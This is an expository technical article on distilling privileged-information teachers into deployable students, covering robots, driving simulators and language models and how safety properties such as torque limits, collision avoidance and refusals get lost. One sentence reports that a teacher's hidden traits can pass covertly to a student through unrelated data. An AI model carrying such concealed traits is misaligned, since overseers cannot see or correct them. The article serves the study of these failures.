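# Safety properties lost when a privileged teacher is distilled into a deployable student

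## How a teacher with extra information trains a deployable student

Many robots, driving systems and language models are trained by copying a teacher. Engineers first build the teacher, a system that performs a task well because it has privileged information, meaning inputs that are unavailable in ordinary use. They then train a student to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from the inputs it will have after deployment, a process called distillation. The student may not inherit the teacher's safety properties, such as staying inside a motor's torque limit, stopping for a pedestrian or declining to help build a bomb, because it copies the teacher's actions without the information behind them.

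Driving is the clearest example. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a program can look up the exact position of every car and pedestrian, the state of every traffic light and the course of every lane. A real car can't look these up and has to rely on cameras, so researchers have an expert drive using the simulator's records and train a camera-only student to imitate it. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes such experts as ubiquitous in simulated driving research.

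Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) named the method in *Learning by cheating*. They argued that training directly on camera images combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act, so they separated them. Their teacher was a network that received a ground-truth map of a 64-metre square around the car, with layers for road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It learned to act from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The student received one forward-facing camera image and learned to predict the teacher's waypoints, the points the car should steer through. Both networks also received the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

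The student completed every route of the original CARLA benchmark in a town and in weather it had not trained on. That benchmark did not count collisions or red-light violations as failures, so Chen and colleagues counted them separately. In most conditions, the student had at most a tenth as many as the previous best system.

The ablation is more instructive than the headline result. In one test condition, direct imitation of the autopilot finished 20% of the routes, and the basic two-stage version finished 16%. Success rose to 64% when the teacher also labelled situations that the student had driven itself into, to 96% when the teacher instead supplied waypoints for all four possible commands at every frame, and to 100% with both. Splitting the training into two stages therefore did not help by itself here, though both weak versions also lacked the steering noise that earlier work had added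 to its recordings. The gains came from having a teacher that can produce an answer for any situation and any command, which a fixed recording cannot do.

For walking and grasping robots, a large part of the reason for training in two stages is to save computation. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a reward, needs a great many simulated steps, and rendering a camera image for each one is slow. Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024), in *SoloParkour*, call it impractical to train a walking policy this way from scratch on depth images. Mosbach and Behnke (2025), in *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning*, had the same problem with a grasping robot whose student relies on a large image-segmentation model, which would have taken too much computation to run during reinforcement learning. They therefore trained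 the teacher to grasp using the simulator's object positions, and the student to infer the object's state from a history of imperfect detections.

### The set-up in symbols

Write $s$ for the full state of the world and $o$ for what the student receives, which may be a single observation or the whole history of observations so far. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions $a$. The teacher's policy is $\mu(a \mid s)$ and the student's is $\pi(a \mid o)$, in the notation of Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*. Partial observability means that $o$ does not reveal everything in $s$ that matters for the choice. Distillation looks for the student that minimises

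$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of training situations. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the student's probabilities predict the teacher's actions. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows fastest where the student gives little probability to an action the teacher often takes. Suppose the teacher brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise drives on. The divergence is about 0.37 if the student brakes with probability 0.5, and about 1.76 if it brakes with probability 0.1.

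Robots usually output continuous quantities such as joint angles, for which the loss is more often the squared difference between the teacher's and student's actions. This is equivalent to using the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal fixed width, which is proportional to the squared distance between their centres.

The formula does not guarantee that $o$ contains enough information to predict the teacher's actions. When $o$ does not, the student can learn only the statistical average of those actions, as Li and colleagues note. The remaining difference between the teacher and the best possible copy is called the imitation gap.

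### Where the training situations come from

The distribution $d$ matters a good deal. In behaviour cloning, the oldest and simplest choice, the teacher acts, engineers record the situations it meets, and the student trains on the recording. A good teacher rarely gets into difficulty, so the recording contains few examples of recovering from it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a student that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the teacher's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors when it acts for $T$ steps itself, because one mistake may lead to situations unlike any in the recording, where it makes more mistakes. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

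Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

1. The teacher acts, and a first student trains on the recording.
2. The current student acts, mistakes included, and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action it would have taken there.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, a new student trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

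After enough rounds, the best student in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\mu) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $J$ is the total expected cost of a run and $u$ bounds the extra cost of one wrong action if the teacher took over right after it. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one slip is enough to wreck the run, $u$ can itself grow with $T$ and the advantage disappears.

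The term $\epsilon_N$ is the disagreement with the teacher that even the best available student would show on the situations collected over the $N$ rounds. Extra rounds bring the student closer to this minimum, but they do not lower it when the disagreement arises because the camera cannot detect what the teacher reacted to.

Language-model researchers make the same distinction under different names. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Off-policy distillation trains the student on text that the teacher or some other source wrote. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, with the teacher scoring each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the motivation for the on-policy method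 to DAgger and gives the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. Since the teacher's own solution doesn't show how to continue from that step, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens there.

Song and Zheng also separate the choice of which situations the student trains on from the choice of how much extra information the teacher receives in each. Moving from off-policy to on-policy training changes only which situations the student trains on.

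The divergence can be taken in either direction. The formula above is the forward KL, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do. The reverse KL swaps the two policies and penalises the student for actions the teacher is unlikely to take, so a student that cannot fully match the teacher tends to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely actions and drop the rest.

### The same set-up in a walking robot and a language model

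*RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to cross slopes, stairs and stepping stones. Each teacher specialised in one type of terrain and received noise-free joint readings and a height map of the surrounding ground, 1.6 by 1.0 metres with a point every 10 centimetres. The student received noisy joint readings and, ten times a second, depth images of 48 by 27 pixels. It learned by DAgger with a squared-error loss. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used much the same arrangement on a four-legged robot. Its student used delayed depth images to estimate the features that the teacher had computed from the map.

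A height map is cleaner than a depth image, and Chane-Sane and colleagues point out that it can also include ground that lies behind an obstacle, outside the camera's view, or in a frame that has not arrived yet.

With language models the privileged information is usually text, and it comes in three main forms.

The teacher's extra information can be a written safety policy. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted a model with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They then trained a model to give the same token probabilities without the conversations. *Aya Model* (2024) applies the idea to refusals in many languages. A safety preamble prompts the teacher to decline harmful requests, and the student trains on those refusals paired with the requests alone. *Deliberative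 Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, in which the teacher receives the relevant safety policies and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The student learns to produce both the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone. These methods train on the teacher's text or probabilities, but *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) includes an on-policy version, with a safety prompt for judging whether a statement violates safety standards.

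The extra information can also be hidden reasoning. Companies that sell access to the strongest models often withhold the chain of thought, the working a model writes before it acts, and release only the actions and perhaps a summary. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) observe that this breaks the usual distillation procedure, because anyone training a student can record what the successful model did but not the reasoning behind it.

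The teacher's extra information can be the reference answer to a problem. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a single model as both student and teacher, which is called self-distillation. As student, the model receives a problem, such as finding the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. As teacher, it receives the same problem with the worked solution, which ends in 14. The student writes an attempt, and at each point in that attempt the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, without writing anything itself. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that each update raises a token's score where the student gave it a lower probability than the teacher did, and lowers the score where the student gave it a higher one.

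These kinds of privileged information differ in how hard they are for the student to recover. A safety policy that stays the same for every prompt can, in principle, be stored in the student's weights. A reference answer changes with every problem but follows from it, so a capable enough student could work it out. A student with a memory can recall ground that a robot's camera passed a second ago. No student can recover the position of a pedestrian who has been hidden behind a parked van the whole time. Although the formula has the same form in every case, applying a conclusion from one case to another often needs a separate argument.

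### The safety properties at issue

For robots, the most exact property is constraint satisfaction. Chane-Sane and colleagues write each constraint as a function $c_i(s,a)$ that is positive when an action breaks a limit, and require

$$\mathbb{P}\big[c_i(s,a) > 0\big] \le \epsilon_i$$

over the situations the policy meets. For the torque $\tau_k$ at joint $k$, the function is simply $|\tau_k| - \tau^{\text{lim}}$. Their robot has weak motors and a 3D-printed shell, so violations can break it. Mosbach and Behnke enforced contact limits differently, by ending the teacher's training episode whenever the arm, table or bin registered too much force, which cost the teacher all the reward it could still have earned.

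In plain imitation, the student learns a safety constraint only through the teacher's example, because the imitation loss does not include the constraint. Suppose a teacher applies 2.4 newton-metres of torque to a motor with a limit of 2.5. A student that applies 2.2 and a student that applies 2.6 have the same squared error, but the second breaks the limit.

Collision avoidance is also a constraint, but driving researchers normally report it as the number of crashes over a distance or set of routes.

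Language models have looser counterparts, such as refusal and expressed doubt. Refusal means declining a request that the model should not fulfil. It is usually measured by the jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer. Expressed doubt is part of what Askell and colleagues call honesty. A model should indicate accurately how unsure it is, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

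### Four ways to lose a property

A student may lack a safety property that its teacher appeared to have. This can happen for four reasons, and each requires a different fix.

- Missing information. The teacher's safe action depended on something absent from $o$. *PointWalker* (2026), a study of four-legged walking, puts the limit bluntly: distillation "cannot add information the student never senses". If this is the cause, giving the student the missing input should restore the property.
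- Missing demonstrations. The student's inputs would have been enough, but the training examples never included the safe behaviour. A recording of faultless driving contains no recoveries, and a set of answers to harmless questions contains no refusals. Adding such examples is both the test and the cure.
- Forgetting. The student had the property before distillation, and training on something else wore it away. Robert and Qader list the loss of earlier capabilities among the risks of self-distillation. A test of the same model before and after training brings it to light.
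- Flaws in the teacher. The student copied faithfully, and the fault was already there. Testing the teacher is the obvious check, though the training data may look innocent. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding that a teacher's hidden traits can pass to a student through data unrelated to them.

In practice, missing information can also lead to missing demonstrations. A driving student that lacks a piece of information makes mistakes that take it to places where its teacher never drove, so it has no demonstrations to learn from there. A crash count alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart. Retraining with DAgger helps distinguish them because it supplies the missing demonstrations but not the missing information.

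## Why the student learns an average of the teacher's actions

A student can be unsafe simply because it lacks information that the teacher has, even with unlimited recordings, a network of any size and a teacher that never makes a mistake. If the teacher reacts to something absent from the student's inputs, the student cannot copy the reaction. The imitation loss instead trains the student to mix the actions that the teacher took in all the situations that look the same to the student.

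### The derivation

Take a single observation $o$. Several states can produce it, just as a camera image of a parked van is the same whether or not someone is standing behind the van. Let $p(s \mid o)$ be the share of training situations with observation $o$ in which the true state was $s$. Averaging the teacher's policy with these shares gives

$$\bar\mu(a \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\,\mu(a \mid s).$$

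The student's loss at $o$ is the KL divergence from the teacher, weighted by the same shares:

$$L(o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o) \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $\bar\mu$ inside the logarithm splits it in two:

$$\log\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid o)} = \log\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\bar\mu(a \mid o)} + \log\frac{\bar\mu(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

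The last logarithm does not contain $s$, so summing over the states simply replaces the $\mu$ in front of it with $\bar\mu$. The loss becomes

$$L(o) = \underbrace{\sum_s p(s \mid o)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\bar\mu(\cdot \mid o)\big)}_{\text{the same for every student}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\mu(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)}_{\text{depends on the student}}.$$

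Training can change only the second term, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \bar\mu$. The best student therefore follows the averaged policy.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that the student learns an average of the teacher's actions when trained with the cross-entropy loss, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for the KL divergence. Both proofs assume the student is flexible enough to represent the average.

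Warrington and colleagues also cover the case in which the student acts during training, as in DAgger. The shares $p(s \mid o)$ then come from the student's own runs. Under ideal conditions, repeated training still converges to an average of the teacher's actions, weighted by these shares.

When the action is a number, such as a speed, and the loss is the squared error, the student settles on a single value. If $a^*$ is the teacher's action, the expected error of answering $a$ is

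$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a^* - a)^2 \mid o\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a^* \mid o) + \big(a - \mathbb{E}[a^* \mid o]\big)^2,$$

so the best student outputs the mean of the teacher's actions, and the variance remains as error.

### A pedestrian behind a van

A van parked at the kerb hides a pedestrian on 1 pass in 10. The teacher receives the pedestrian's position from the simulator. It stops if someone is there and otherwise drives past at 50 km/h, so it never hits anyone. The student receives a camera image, which looks the same whether or not a pedestrian is behind the van. If a pedestrian steps out, the student cannot brake in time from anything near 50 km/h.

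A student that matches the teacher's probabilities drives on in 90% of passes and stops in 10%, at random. A pedestrian is there in 10% of passes whether the student stops or not, so it hits someone in 9% of all passes and stops when no one is there in another 9%. A student trained on squared error always drives at the mean speed, 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 45 km/h, and hits every pedestrian who steps out. Always taking the likelier action doesn't help either, because the student then drives past at 50 km/h every time.

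A driver who can't see behind the van should slow down before reaching it. The teacher never slows down as a precaution, because its privileged input always shows whether it needs to stop. The demonstrations therefore contain no examples of this caution, and the loss also penalizes it. Passing at 20 km/h every time has a mean squared error of 0.9 × 30² + 0.1 × 20² = 850, compared with 225 for passing at 45 km/h and 250 for passing at 50 km/h. Training would make an initially cautious student speed up.

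The mean action can be wrong in every state. If a teacher passes an obstacle on the left or the right depending on traffic that the student can't detect, the mean steering angle may point straight at the obstacle.

Engineers can shift the average by changing how often the hazard occurs in training. With a pedestrian on half the passes, the student trained with squared error would drive at 25 km/h, which might be slow enough. But that speed depends on the make-up of the training set, not on the car's braking distance.

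Warrington and colleagues built a similar scene in CARLA, in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. Their hand-coded teacher slowed down near the truck if there was a child and kept to the speed limit if there wasn't. The student learned by DAgger from greyscale front-camera images, and its collision rate was still high at the end of training. Warrington and colleagues explain that such a student accelerates towards the truck and brakes only when it sees the child, which is too late to be sure of avoiding a collision. Missing demonstrations probably don't explain the collisions, because the teacher labelled the situations that the student itself reached.

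### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

The fixed term in the derivation is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action $A$ and the hidden state $S$, $I(A; S \mid O = o)$. It measures how much knowing the hidden state improves a prediction of the teacher's action over a prediction from the observation alone. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove the same result for language models in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, with the reference solution to a problem in place of the hidden state.

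In the van example, the hidden state settles the teacher's action completely. The mutual information is therefore the whole uncertainty of a 90/10 guess:

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.325.$$

A million recordings of the van would let the student estimate the 10% more precisely, but they would not show who is behind it on the next pass. A larger network would arrive at the same estimate. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) formally states that the mutual information depends on the teacher and on how the hidden information is distributed, not on the student's parameters. Whatever its capacity, the student can therefore never match the teacher's distribution (*DemoPSD*, 2026).

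A low final loss is poor evidence that the student is a safe copy. If the pedestrian is there on only 1 pass in 1,000, the loss floor drops from 0.325 to about 0.008, yet the student now drives on in 99.9% of passes and hits 99.9% of the pedestrians. A rare hazard adds little to the imitation loss, however much harm it does. More generally, Warrington and colleagues state that a student with a small but non-zero divergence from its teacher can earn an arbitrarily low reward.

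*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which distilling a perfect teacher does not change the student. The task is to write a string of $T$ binary digits that are all the same. The student writes random digits and succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher is given the last digit of the string the student has just written and outputs that digit at every position, so it always succeeds. But whatever digits the student has written so far, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The averaged teacher therefore gives each digit a probability of 1/2 at every position, which the student already does.

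Not all the loss that remains in practice is of this kind. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of robots whose teacher also receives information about the future, splits the loss into three parts:

- what the future adds to a prediction of the teacher's action, beyond everything available in the present;
- what the student loses because it receives a compressed summary of the present;
- the student's own fitting error.

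More training reduces the fitting error and a richer summary reduces the compression loss, but neither reduces the error from not seeing the future. Diagnosing a high training loss requires separating these three errors, because each of them raises it.

The floor on the student's loss may also do harm during training. Each example trains the student towards the action that was right given that example's hidden information. With unlimited data the student would learn the average of these actions, but with a finite data set it can reduce its loss by memorising coincidences, such as a pedestrian having been behind the blue van on one particular street. Language models have a similar problem, learning spurious links between the prompt and the hidden information, which *Self-Distilled RLVR* attributes to this leftover term in the loss.

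A reference answer follows from its problem, so the floor would be zero for a student that could work out the answer. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to information that the student does not recover from its input.

### Why the student never learns to look first

Slowing down for the van is a precaution. Imitation also fails in tasks where the student could give up a little reward to find out what it is missing. Warrington and colleagues demonstrated both failures in two small grid worlds, with a reward of −2 for every step, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard.

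In Frozen Lake, the hazard is a patch of weak ice somewhere among nine interior squares. The teacher receives its position, but the student receives an image that does not show it, so the student should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, the student does not know at first where the hazard is, but can detour to a button that reveals the hazard's position.

Li and colleagues use an even simpler version with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 1, opening the other gives none, and listening for the tiger subtracts 0.1. In a variant without listening, the reward is 2 for opening the left door when it is safe and 1 for opening the right door when it is safe.

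Weihs and colleagues describe a task called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, the first door gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code that the agent must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the door that gives 2 changes from episode to episode. A teacher that knows which door gives 2 opens it at once.

| Task | Teacher with full information | Student that imitates it | Best policy without the hidden information |
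|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Two doors, listening allowed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two doors, unequal payoffs | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Poisoned Doors, four doors | 2 | −0.67 | 1 |

The figures for the grid worlds follow from the rewards. In Frozen Lake, a straight crossing of four steps would pass over three of the nine squares, so the student would fall through in one run out of three. The reward would be 12 in two runs out of three and about −104 in the third, which averages roughly −26.7. Walking around the edge takes eight steps and earns 4 every time. In Tiger Door, taking seven steps to the right place gives a reward of 6, and taking seven steps to the wrong one gives −114. Choosing between them at random averages −54, while pressing the button takes only two extra steps.

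The teacher already has the information the button reveals, so it presses the button with probability zero in every state. The student learns an average of those probabilities, so it never presses the button either. DAgger can't fix this, because even when the student is next to the button, the teacher labels that state with the next step towards the goal. If the student pressed the button by accident, it could copy the teacher perfectly from then on, but nothing in the training teaches it to press the button.

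*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a version closer to a real robot. The teacher observes all eight squares around it and walks to the goal without ever turning. The student observes only the three squares it is facing, so it would need to turn often to avoid obstacles, but the teacher never demonstrates turning.

In the two-door task with unequal rewards, the student does not need to look. It should always choose the left door, which gives the larger reward, but it has learned to pick each door half the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to converting the reward into a set of actions to copy, which discards how much each outcome was worth. The van example has the same problem, because the teacher's actions do not show how much worse a collision is than a needless stop.

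Further training by reinforcement learning does not always undo the damage. In Poisoned Doors, a student that has first imitated the teacher must unlearn opening the other doors and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting with imitation is strictly worse here than using reinforcement learning from the start. In their experiments, pure imitation earned a reward of −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning earned 0, compared with 1 for entering the code.

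A teacher with less information can be the better choice, as Weihs and colleagues show with a task called Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and looks for a goal at one end or the other. The teacher has access to the goal's location, but the student detects only nearby squares, so it learns to step left or right with equal probability until it detects an end. If it has to get nine squares from the start to do so, a straight walk takes 9 steps and this random walk takes 81 on average.

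They then trained students by behaviour cloning in a two-dimensional version, using teachers with different detection ranges and repeating each pairing 25 times. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher detected exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when the teacher detected even slightly farther. The largest differences in range did not always produce the worst students.

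### When copying works

Warrington and colleagues call a teacher and student identifiable if the divergence between them is zero in the situations the student reaches. If this holds for every optimal teacher in a task, and the student is flexible enough, imitation converges to the best policy available to the student, which earns as much reward as the teacher. Equivalently, according to *RAIL* (2026), the gap vanishes if the teacher's action is independent of the teacher's observation given the student's observation.

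The student can match the teacher if its inputs reveal whatever the teacher reacts to, or if the teacher doesn't react to anything hidden. For example, a teacher that passes every parked van at 20 km/h is easy to copy, even though it receives the pedestrian's position. Two training methods build on this. A2D, by Warrington and colleagues, adjusts the teacher, and ADVISOR, by Weihs and colleagues, switches to reinforcement learning where imitation fails.

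Good sensors alone are not enough. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, measure how informative observations are with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the observation reveals the state. For a detector that is right 75% of the time whichever of two states is true, $\gamma$ is 0.5. They prove that for any $\gamma$ below 1 there is a task with a single step, two states, two observations and two actions in which the distilled student falls short of the best possible student by at least

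$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\gamma)}{4},$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the 75% detector, that is a shortfall of almost 0.125. It persists with infinite data, for any choice of training situations and for a whole family of divergences that includes the KL in either direction. Changing the loss function within this family does not help.

Cai and colleagues then give a condition under which distillation does work. The first observation must reveal the starting state, and from then on the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. A student can then track the hidden state step by step, and the data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If its tracking goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ over a run of $T$ steps, it loses at most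 $T\epsilon$ in reward. The condition covers tasks in which each observation can come from only one state, and tasks in which the last few observations determine the current state. The hidden pedestrian example does not satisfy it, because nothing the student has received determines whether someone is there.

### Recovering hidden information from history

Many hidden facts stay the same for a while and affect what the student observes. For example, a robot cannot measure a floor's friction directly, but it slips more on a wet floor. A student with a memory can use such evidence to gradually work out what the teacher knew. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* and find that success depends on whether the teacher or the student is acting while the training situations are collected.

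The simplest task has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The teacher knows which one and pulls it most of the time. After each pull, the student receives a signal, "right" or "wrong", which is sometimes false. The student could soon identify the correct lever by trying different ones and keeping count of the signals. On-policy students did this and came to match the teacher wherever the signal carried any information. Off-policy students failed over a wide range of settings. In one, the student picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in one episode out of five even after 2,000 pulls.

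This happens because the student treats its own past actions as if the teacher had taken them. In the recordings it trains on, the past actions are the teacher's and are excellent evidence about the hidden fact, so the student learns to rely on them. After deployment, the past actions are the student's own and contain no such evidence, but it still relies on them in the same way.

Suppose the teacher pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is false 20% of the time. The student pulls lever 3 at random and the signal is "wrong". A student that reasoned correctly would use only the signal, which multiplies the odds of lever 3 against any other lever by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The off-policy student also counts its own pull as if the teacher had made it, which multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.025 = 36. Its odds on lever 3 therefore rise by a factor of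 36 × 1/4 = 9 after a failure, and they rise again with every further failure.

Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and they cite reports from driving research of students trained on recordings that repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command. In the van example, a teacher that knows what is behind the van drives fast only when the road is clear, so high speed in its recordings is evidence of safety. A student that receives its own speed as an input can learn that connection and then treat its own high speed as a sign that no one is behind the van.

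The same pattern appeared in two simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed, which the teacher knew from the start. In one task, the student received only a signal showing whether it was above or below the target. In the other, it received the target itself, but not until step 200. A behaviour-cloning student performed worse when given the last five time steps than when given only the current one. A DAgger student with the same history showed no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the teacher's actions better than a DAgger student without a history.

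The theory behind these results assumes that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and that the teacher can recover from the student's early mistakes with limited loss of reward. Under these conditions, on-policy training can bring the student's average reward per step up to the teacher's as the run gets longer. For off-policy training, the corresponding bound on lost reward adds up the errors made over the whole run, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the student loses that much in some tasks.

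This guarantee is weaker for safety than it sounds, because an average over an ever longer run gives almost no weight to the first few seconds, when the student knows least. A robot that recognizes within two seconds that the floor is wet satisfies the theorem even if it always slips once first. If that slip breaks the robot, the second condition fails and the theorem no longer applies.

### Random dynamics and noisier teachers

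Walking robots are an intermediate case because their observations are informative but imperfect, and the hidden part of the state keeps changing. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) ask when distillation is good enough in this case and when it is better to train the student directly by reinforcement learning.

They analyse a model in which an observation identifies the state except with some small probability $\delta$, when it may be misleading. If the state changes in a fully predictable way, each new observation narrows down the possibilities and nothing widens them again. A student that receives the last $L$ observations and learns by a variant of DAgger then falls short of the teacher by at most

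$$O(\delta) + 2T\sqrt{n}\,(8\delta)^{L/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of states, $T$ is the number of steps and a whole run earns at most 1. With $\delta = 0.01$, 100 states and 100 steps, the second part is about 0.08 for eight observations and under 0.01 for ten. The first part stays however long the memory is, because the student is still uncertain in its opening steps.

Random changes in the state remove the benefit of a longer memory. In the worst case, the state is redrawn at every step, so old observations contain no information about the current state. The student then misreads the state with a probability of about $\delta$ at each step. Song and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which the difference between the student's runs and the teacher's grows in proportion to $\delta T$ for every memory length. Reinforcement learning works on such tasks because it optimizes actions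 under uncertainty instead of imitating the teacher.

Experiments with simulated walkers support the same conclusion. Without added randomness, DAgger gave the best results on a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid, and took less time than reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motor commands of the dog and the humanoid. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally did better relative to DAgger. Longer histories sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help distillation.

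In the same experiments, Song and colleagues found that changing only the teacher's training could reduce the gap. They trained teachers under five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and distilled each one into a student that had to walk with noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a modest one for the dog.

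The paper's explanation is that a teacher trained with noise acts more smoothly, taking similar actions in similar states. When the student confuses two such states, the average of the teacher's two actions is close to both, so the student loses little by learning it. In terms of the derivation, the student still lacks the hidden information, but the teacher's action depends on it less. The benefit disappeared when the student's environment had no randomness and the student rarely confused states.

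The method suits hidden differences that call for small adjustments, but it helps less when the right actions are far apart, such as stopping and driving on. Song and colleagues leave tasks that require active information-gathering as an open problem. In Tiger Door, a teacher trained with motor noise would still be given the hazard's position, so it would have no reason to press the button.

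## Walking robots: which constraints the student keeps

A walking robot must respect limits on its own body, such as the torque in its motors, and avoid hazards around it, such as a gap in the ground. A student that copies a teacher with a perfect terrain map seems to keep its torque within limits more reliably than it avoids gaps. The main evidence is a 2024 study of a small four-legged robot, and work from 2025 and 2026 allows a partial check.

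### A bound on the student's violations

Reinforcement learning with constraints usually gives each constraint a cost $c(s,a)$ and caps the total cost over a run. For a torque limit, steps below the limit have negative costs, which can offset violations in the total. If the limit is 3 newton-metres, a step at 4 has a cost of 1 and a step at 1 has a cost of −2, so their total is −1, which satisfies a cap of zero. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the requirement introduced earlier, that a step's cost may exceed zero with probability at most $\epsilon$. For a policy that acts 50 times a second, $\epsilon = 0.01$ allows one violation every two seconds on average.

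If the teacher meets this requirement, the student's extra violations depend on how often it acts differently. Imagine running both from the same starting state with the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same situation, and the student breaks a limit only when the teacher does. Let $\eta$ be the average probability per step, in the teacher's situations, that their choices differ. Over $T$ steps, the chance of any difference is at most $T\eta$, so

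$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{student}}[\text{any violation}] \le \mathbb{P}_{\text{teacher}}[\text{any violation}] + T\eta.$$

In a ten-second run of 500 steps, a student that acts differently from its teacher once in 100,000 steps adds at most half a percentage point to the probability of violating a constraint. This guarantee is useful, and it is attainable if the student's inputs determine the teacher's action. But suppose the course has places where the camera image does not show whether the ground continues, and the student acts differently from the teacher in 30% of them. With one such place per run, the bound on the increase is 30 percentage points. With four, it is 120, which is uninformative because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

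In practice, engineers measure the training loss, not $\eta$. *RAIL* includes a bound on lost reward in terms of that loss. Counting each violation as a reward of −1 turns it into a bound on violations:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{student}}[c > 0] - \mathbb{P}_{\text{teacher}}[c > 0] \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\kappa}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average KL divergence in the teacher's situations, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later steps slightly less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about $283\sqrt{\kappa}$, so guaranteeing a rise below one percentage point requires $\kappa$ to be about $10^{-9}$. If one observation in 1,000 were as ambiguous as the parked van, with its loss floor of 0.325, $\kappa$ would be at least 0.000325. The bound would then be at least 5.1, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

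Song and colleagues separate the hidden information from the student's learning errors. Their student forms beliefs about the state from its history and acts as the teacher would in a state drawn from those beliefs. The probability of any event, including a violation, then differs between the student's runs and the teacher's by at most

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t.$$

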